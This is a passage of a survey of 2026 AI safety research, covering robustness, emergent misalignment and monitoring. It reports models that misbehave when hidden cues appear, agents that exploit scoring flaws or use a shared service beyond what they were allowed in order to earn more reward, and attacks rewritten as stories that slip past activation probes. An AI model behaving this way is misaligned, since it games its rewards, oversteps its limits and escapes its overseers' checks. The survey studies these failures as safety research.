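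### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later tested whether such repairs remove the misalignment or only confine it to certain situations.

In one experiment, researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the original eight questions both in the usual way and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

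| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, usual format | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, usual format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in good data left some misbehaviour that the standard questions missed, so the problem looked almost solved. Training on good conversations afterwards had a similar weakness. Even after 10,000 of them, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

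Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Like the 2018 pneumonia model, which used signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, GPT-4o had learned to rely on a feature of the context that correlated with the answer in training.

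A third repair, *inoculation prompting*, adds a note to the bad training examples saying the behaviour is acceptable there, to keep the model from treating it as normal elsewhere. It worked on standard questions, but notes of a similar form could later trigger misalignment, even if they said the opposite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites separate work in which the method made two of six models more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

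These repairs are still useful because they often eliminated misalignment in ordinary conversation and reduced it when the cues were present. Early stopping may reduce misalignment more in some models. Under hostile prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like a version trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen model behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

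### From chat to agents

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, led by MacDiarmid, reported a case closer to commercial practice. Their models learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored during reinforcement learning in production environments, and misalignment then spread to other behaviour. The researchers next applied standard RLHF, which uses people's ratings of answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) summarises such a result as good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools. Dubiński and colleagues describe the Anthropic finding as an earlier example of conditional misalignment.

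*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* distinguishes two assumptions behind safety training. The first is that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The second is that it survives when developers connect the model to a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and lets it act. According to the paper, the second is more neglected. A polite refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about what the same model will do forty steps into a task, after reading files and messages from other people. Models may also be able to distinguish tests from real use, which would make good test results even weaker evidence.

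*ClawSafety* (2026), a study of agents, cites work by Plaut in which the effects of safety training persisted through later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agentic tasks.

One possible reason for the gap is that safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks than competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, using a simple control problem. A controller has to steer a system well, and in the safe version it must also withstand the worst disturbances. They compared the *Lipschitz constants* of the two versions, which limit how much the best controller can change when the task changes slightly. In many cases the constant was higher for the safe version, so its best controller can change more between similar tasks.

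Suppose the constant, which limits how much the best controller can change per unit of difference between tasks, is 2 without the safety requirement and 10 with it. If a new task differs from the nearest training task by 0.1, the best controller can differ by at most 0.2 without the requirement and by up to 1 with it. What worked on the old task is then a much poorer guide to acting safely on the new one. Experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a language model handling customer records fitted this prediction. Agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on training tasks, but copied the safe teacher much less well on new tasks.

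In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) found more encouraging results with a different method. Shen built tasks in which an agent could complete the work within the rules but earn more reward by breaking them, for example by using more of a shared service than allowed. When these tasks made up 25% of the training tasks and the reward counted only work done, the agent earned extra reward by breaking the rules in 97.9% of attempts on one task after 128 updates.

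Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from an agent's reward whenever the record of its actions contained a violation. In principle, honesty is the better strategy if the penalty exceeds the difference between the best reward available by cheating and the best available honestly. If those rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty must exceed 0.3. Agents trained with the penalty and agents trained on work alone both did all the work on 32 new tasks whose requirements changed along the way, but the first group finished safely 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the second.

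Slutzky and colleagues showed that safe behaviour can be harder to carry over to new situations than ability, which is compatible with Shen's finding that some of it can carry over. But Shen's environments detect every violation automatically. A company training an agent to handle email or negotiate contracts has no complete record of which actions were wrong.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

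If training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, developers can add a monitor. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the internal numbers a language model computes while processing a text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

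Their main difficulty was distributional shift in input length. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but Gemini users can submit whole code repositories with a request somewhere inside. The table gives the error rates for some of the designs, with an ordinary language model for comparison.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
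|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the text | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest score, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the first failure. Suppose each word of a harmful request scores 4 and every other word scores −1. A 100-word prompt with 80 harmful words averages 3, so the probe flags it. Add 9,900 words of harmless code and the average falls to −0.96, although the request hasn't changed. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a long text gives the probe many more chances to find one misleading word, which can cause many false alarms. As a compromise, the sliding window averages ten neighbouring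 pieces of text at a time and takes the highest average.

Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, which checked only the cases where the probe was uncertain. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower measured error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google drew on these findings for the probes it has since deployed in Gemini.

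The repair addressed only length. The sliding-window probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The new designs also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What earlier research contributed

The work on probes draws most heavily on earlier research on distributional shift. Like that research, it has a clear right answer for each input, a known change in the data and a count of errors. Kramár and colleagues chose their alarm thresholds using data from different sources than the final test, which avoids the advance knowledge of test data that had made early out-of-distribution detectors look better than they were.

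In their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues also drew directly on the literature on distributional shift. They cited the 2009 book on dataset shift, ImageNet-C and the tests of classifiers on new ImageNet photographs, and suggested that methods for finding patterns common to several environments might help agents learn the right goal. Their most successful fix, more varied training data, was also what had helped most with image classifiers. The paper *CoinRun* proposed an algorithm that keeps learning on the changed levels without reward information, much as domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from a new setting. Langosco and colleagues added a way to distinguish an agent's competence from its goal, including experiments such as the permeable wall.

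Research on emergent misalignment borrowed less from robustness research. EMERGE measures capability separately, much as robustness studies control for general accuracy, and it excludes familiar subjects, which is a standard precaution. But an open question, such as what a model would do as ruler of the world, has no answer key. Researchers had to use other language models as judges, and those judges can disagree or misread an answer. They also needed tools for changing a model's internal features to find out which ones cause the behaviour.

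Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is poorly suited to conditional misalignment. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the dangerous prompts resembled the bad training examples more than the safe prompts did. A detector built around the fine-tuning data could therefore accept the dangerous prompts and flag the safe ones.

### Will commercial pressure fix these failures?

Critch's argument about robustness also applies to these failures. A company can't sell an assistant that recommends bank robbery, or an agent that ignores its instructions, so it will pay for a solution. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI did its own research on emergent misalignment, and Google put its improved probes into a product. The two newest models in EMERGE were also the least susceptible. Early stopping has little downside, and Shen's penalty did not reduce the work that agents completed. In *The state of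 AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observed that models had become better aligned on several measures as they became more capable.

Barak thought the improvement was too slow for the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and he listed adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking among the remaining problems. This gap might persist because, as Slutzky and colleagues' results suggest, training that is enough to make an agent competent on new tasks may not be enough to make it safe on them.

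Buyers can also easily overlook conditional misalignment. A customer who tried one of Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models on ordinary questions would have found little or nothing wrong with it. The company that made it could have missed the problem too, because the model passed the standard tests.

The incentive can even favour the wrong behaviour. In Shen's experiment with the shared service, agents trained only on results did more real work than before, partly by using resources without permission, so a customer paying for completed work would have seen a better product.

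## The tools, researchers and publications that resulted, by 2026

Even if companies would have made their models more accurate without it, robustness research may have given safety engineers methods they would otherwise lack and trained people who later worked on more dangerous systems. The evidence for the methods is stronger than the evidence for the training. Estimates of how much safety research concerns robustness depend heavily on who makes them.

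### Where detection fits in a safety case

Engineers seeking approval for a dangerous machine often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how OOD detection could support safety cases for cars, ships, medical robots and other autonomous systems.

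A safety case applies only under stated conditions, known as the *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these might be certain roads, speeds and amounts of rain. The idea comes from vehicle engineering but resembles the contracts for machine learning called for in the 2016 agenda. If the training data cover part of the domain poorly, engineers can collect more data or narrow the domain, for instance by excluding heavy rain.

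An input can fall outside the domain, or inside it but outside what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so the safety case doesn't cover it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that had enough images, because of how its developers trained it. A detector that compares new images with the training data could catch the rare sign but easily miss the sign that had enough images, because a new image of it would resemble the training data.

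The review finds uses for detection at every stage of development:

| Stage | Purpose of detection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Give developers a target they can measure | A maximum rate of false alarms at a required rate of detection |
| Data collection | Find gaps and wrong labels in the data | Generating artificial images near the edge of the domain |
| Training and verification | Find conditions in which the model is unreliable, and help decide whether to release it | Measuring how far a test image's features lie from those of the training images |
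| Operation | Alert a person, start a fallback or prompt retraining | Predicting a ship's next state and checking whether it looks normal |

Many of the methods in the review come from the research that followed the 2016 agenda, including ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, energy scores and the softmax baseline, which appears at two stages. Safety engineers looking for a detector in 2025 were therefore choosing largely from this literature. Hodge and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Averly and Chao, in which the softmax baseline did best overall, though no detector did best on every dataset and model.

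A good detector doesn't make a machine safe, however. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". They borrow McAllister and co-authors' example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work equally well under black ceilings, but many detectors would raise an alarm there. Frequent false alarms slow a machine down and make its operators distrust it. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

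A detector in a moving car must also give its warning within a guaranteed time, but few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time. Ensembles of networks gave some of the most reliable confidence estimates under shift in 2019, but the review considers them insufficient for use during operation in most safety-critical systems. It accepts them for testing before release and for systems with less demanding safety requirements.

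Some newer work addresses what a machine should do after it detects an unfamiliar situation, a question researchers had largely neglected since 2016. FORTRESS, a 2025 system for mobile robots, uses large pretrained models to plan a fallback as soon as the robot meets something unfamiliar. It accepts plans that keep the robot away from states resembling known failures, so it protects less against kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

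### How much of this is in use

The review mostly covers methods that engineers could use, rather than ones manufacturers have adopted. Hodge and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited work on verifying detectors in safety-critical settings, and that the field still needs a standard for measuring them. Paterson and Habli helped write the guidance on machine-learning safety cases that the review builds on, so they are reviewing an approach they also advocate.

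Existing standards give manufacturers a reason to care about unfamiliar conditions but don't require a particular detector. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design is inadequate for the situation. That includes much of what machine-learning researchers call distributional shift. A manufacturer can respond with a detector, more road tests or a narrower range of operating conditions.

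The nearest thing to a complete example in the review is a 2023 safety case by Markus Borg and co-authors for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The system detects unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The safety case shows how to fit such a detector into a full safety argument, but the system is a research demonstration, so it is not evidence that carmakers do the same.

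In medicine, Zamzmi and co-authors adapted the control charts that factories use to detect when a process drifts. Their charts track how far new medical images differ from earlier ones and alert the user to a change. Kopanitsa's study of four hospital systems comes closer to practical benefit, because it applied measures of calibration and ranking to software in live use. It found deterioration, though such findings help patients only if the hospital acts on them.

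Companies supply some of these tools. According to Hodge and colleagues, the firm Striveworks tests both single inputs and whole batches of data for shift. The clearest case of deployment is Google's Gemini probes, which the company improved after testing them on longer prompts. The probes detect misuse rather than unfamiliar inputs, so there is firmer evidence of practical use for testing under shift than for out-of-distribution detection.

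Large pretrained models may improve detection but also make it harder to evaluate, because the pretraining data may already contain the supposedly unfamiliar test images, as with CLIP. Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that adapting a pretrained model to a particular task can reduce its robustness. A detector that did well before adaptation may therefore not do well afterwards.

### Eight careers

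The claim that robustness research trained safety researchers usually rests on individual careers. Eight of the best known are these:

| Researcher | Earlier work on robustness, detection or calibration | Later work on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Softmax baseline (2016) and ImageNet-C (2018) | Center for AI Safety |
| Mantas Mazeika | Outlier exposure (2018) | Co-wrote *Safetywashing* (2024) |
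| Steven Basart | ImageNet-A (2019) | Co-wrote *Safetywashing* (2024) |
| Saurav Kadavath | Robustness and uncertainty of image classifiers (2019) | Lead author of Anthropic's study of what language models know about their own knowledge (2022) |
| Jacob Steinhardt | ImageNet-A (2019) | Co-founded Transluce (2024), a nonprofit that develops ways to examine AI systems |
| Adam Gleave | Attacks on game-playing agents (2019) | FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit |
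| Zico Kolter | Defences with mathematical guarantees (2017) | Joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee (2024) |
| Aleksander Madry | Adversarial training (2017) | Led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks (2023 to 2024) |

Some skills carried over. Kadavath worked on the uncertainty of image classifiers and then on the calibration of language models. In its argument about exploitable overseers, FAR.AI used the kind of attack on game-playing programs that Gleave had studied earlier.

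The list is weaker evidence that robustness research turned people towards safety. Hendrycks cited the 2016 agenda in his first paper on detection, and Steinhardt co-wrote that agenda, so their concern about safety came before or together with their robustness work. Kolter and Madry fit the claim better, since they were known for work on adversarial examples before OpenAI gave them safety roles. The table also arguably contains four independent cases rather than eight, because Hendrycks wrote robustness papers with Mazeika, Basart, Kadavath and Steinhardt.

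A list of robustness researchers who moved into AI safety cannot show how many did so because of their robustness work. Suppose 100 of 5,000 robustness researchers later take safety jobs. If 90 of 5,000 similar researchers in other parts of image recognition do the same, robustness work accounts for at most about ten of the moves. If only 20 do, it might account for 80. Even that larger difference could arise because people who already cared about safety chose to study robustness.

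Safety leaders also came from other fields. Amodei had worked on speech recognition, and Olah was known for explaining and visualising neural networks. A fair comparison would follow everyone who started a doctorate in each of several areas of machine learning, including those who later joined advertising companies or left research.

Publication records give a rough idea of how few people stay in the field. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 20,690 people who had published papers on AI safety or AI ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 4,564 of them (22%) had written more than one such paper. Some of the others had only just arrived, and some may have published elsewhere, but a single paper on robustness doesn't show that someone has made a career in safety.

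### Grants and training programmes

Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the 2016 agenda, funded adversarial robustness research at several universities in 2021, including work by Kolter and Madry, as part of its programme on risks from advanced AI. It later helped to fund a National Science Foundation programme that excluded ordinary performance gains, and so supported work on robustness that general progress might not produce.

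From 2019 to 2026, 120 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, credited Open Philanthropy. Ten credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder. These acknowledgements don't show whether the research would have happened without the grants. The grants to Kolter and Madry also make their careers harder to interpret. Robustness research may have prepared them for their roles at OpenAI, but so may several years of contact with people worried about catastrophic risk.

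By the 2020s, newcomers could also enter safety research directly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced researchers, had the most safety papers at the same conferences, with 48, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. These figures credit each paper to one leading organisation, which can be a fellowship named only in the acknowledgements. Google DeepMind is far ahead, with 107, if each organisation is credited with every paper that has at least one of its researchers as an author.

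As with the list of careers, the effect of MATS and similar programmes is hard to judge because they select applicants who are able and already interested. But they weaken one argument for robustness research today. In 2017, robustness was one of the few ways a student worried about advanced AI could publish on the subject at a major conference. In 2026 such a student can write about deception or dangerous capabilities from the start.

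### How the count depends on the definition

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, made an early attempt to measure the field for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used a map of science that groups papers by how they cite one another. They found 42 groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained terms such as "adversarial example" or "safe exploration". They then read titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant groups, which left eight.

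Those eight groups contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of AI research. Three of them, with 6,154 papers or about 40% of the total, were about robustness. The largest of the three, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. Their figure is therefore a reasonable measure of adversarial robustness research, but a poor measure of the amount of work on ordinary shift.

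In their map, the two most-cited papers in the robustness groups were the 2014 and 2015 papers that first described adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda, belonged to a different group, which also included popular books about superintelligence and the future of AI. Robustness research grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from about 2017, so the agenda could have contributed to the growth. But the citations suggest that most authors were following up the surprising discovery of adversarial examples, which supports the view that much of the work would have happened without the safety label. The grouping does not rule out some influence from the agenda, because papers can cite work outside their own group.

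Under a narrower definition, robustness makes up a much smaller share of AI safety research. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract into four classes. One class was AI safety, defined as frontier systems and misalignment. Another covered reliability, truthfulness and explainability. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%). Of the 2,328 safety papers from the whole period, 298 (13%) were mainly about adversarial robustness. A paper about a classifier that fails at a new hospital would probably not be classed as safety.

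The 40% and 13% figures cover different publications and define safety differently, so the fall between them is not evidence that robustness research declined. The conference data, which use a single definition, do show a change in emphasis. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The share of safety papers linked to a specialist safety organisation or a safety funder also fell, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

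Distributional shift is more central in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from two specialist conferences. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from selected laboratories and researchers. "Out-of-distribution" was among the terms that most clearly distinguished the safety papers. They sorted the risks in those papers into seven broad types, including "noise and outliers" and "non-stationary distributions", or conditions that change over time.

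That result partly depends on whose papers they included. Their list of organisations contains safety nonprofits, but also Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, which publish a lot of general robustness work. They left out papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, so the sample excludes much of the research most specific to a particular hospital or vehicle. One of the two researchers assigned all the categories, using only titles and abstracts. They found that ethics researchers also study distributional shift, usually by asking whether a model that treats groups fairly in one setting still does so in another.

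Roytburg and Miller treated robustness and distributional shift as part of safety from the outset. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, and concluded that the two communities are deeply divided.

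The division is real but less stark than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with more than one paper had used terms from both sides. The researchers describe the links between the two communities as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network.

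For the claim about training, it would be more useful to know whether robustness researchers work with people who study deceptive or uncontrollable AI. Roytburg and Miller can't determine this because they count both groups as "safety". A network could look closely connected within that category even if the two groups seldom worked together.

CSET later adopted a broader definition. Its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making systems work as intended in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition explicitly includes generalization and distribution shift, which the 2022 search did not look for. It normally excludes work that makes AI more accurate in general, and a paper is less likely to qualify if it presents benchmark gains as critical evidence of its value. Many OOD detection papers do this, so the definition could exclude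 some of them. ETO also warns that its totals are estimates, because a classifier trained to imitate its staff's judgements makes the final decisions.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Some heads of AI companies argue that safety research depends on capability progress, because important problems appear only in the most advanced models. If so, research on older image classifiers would be poor preparation for later work. A 2026 analysis of 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 found little support for the strong version of this argument. A language model scored 477 of them on how far their main result depended on advanced capabilities:

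| Dependence on capabilities | Share of all scored work | Share of the most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No model needed, or a less advanced model was enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| More capable models strengthened the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| The result required a model at the frontier | 2.7% | 7.3% |

One robustness method in the sample worked on ResNet-50, an image classifier used in many of the previous decade's tests, and on two small language models. Universities can therefore do some useful robustness research without the newest systems, and students can learn the methods cheaply. But more capable models often helped, especially in the most-cited work.

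The scores are approximate. A person independently rated ten of the papers; five ratings matched the language model's, and five differed by one level on a four-level scale. The sample came from reviews written for the AI safety community, so it probably missed most papers on image benchmarks. The analysis also measures only how much safety research gains from capabilities, not the reverse effect that Hendrycks and Christiano debated.

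### Robustness among the priorities of 2026

Robustness still appears on broad lists of what safety researchers should do. One such list is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers, officials and employees of leading AI companies. The document's definition of robustness covers both unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks.

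The document focuses mostly on attacks and has a section on adversarial robustness. It gives the example of a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It describes adversarial training as standard but flawed, though it reports that developers have made their defences much harder to break. A separate section on testing calls for methods that show whether systems remain trustworthy in new situations, including unprecedented "black swan" events.

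The document has no section devoted to distributional shift. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and therefore many of the applications for which Hodge and colleagues recommend OOD detectors. It covers related concerns under other names, such as the gap between an agent's test results and its reliability in practice, and the need to monitor agents while they run.

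Casper and Mindermann thus emphasise the parts of the 2016 agenda that fit language models and agents: resisting attacks, testing in new conditions and intervening when something goes wrong. They give much less space to keeping a classifier accurate on a new kind of photograph. Hendrycks and Gleave were among the contributors, and Dawn Song, who wrote a 2019 robustness paper with Hendrycks, Mazeika and Kadavath, was on the steering committee. Their involvement shows that robustness researchers gained influence over the safety agenda, but it also means that the agenda is not an independent judgement of their subject's importance.
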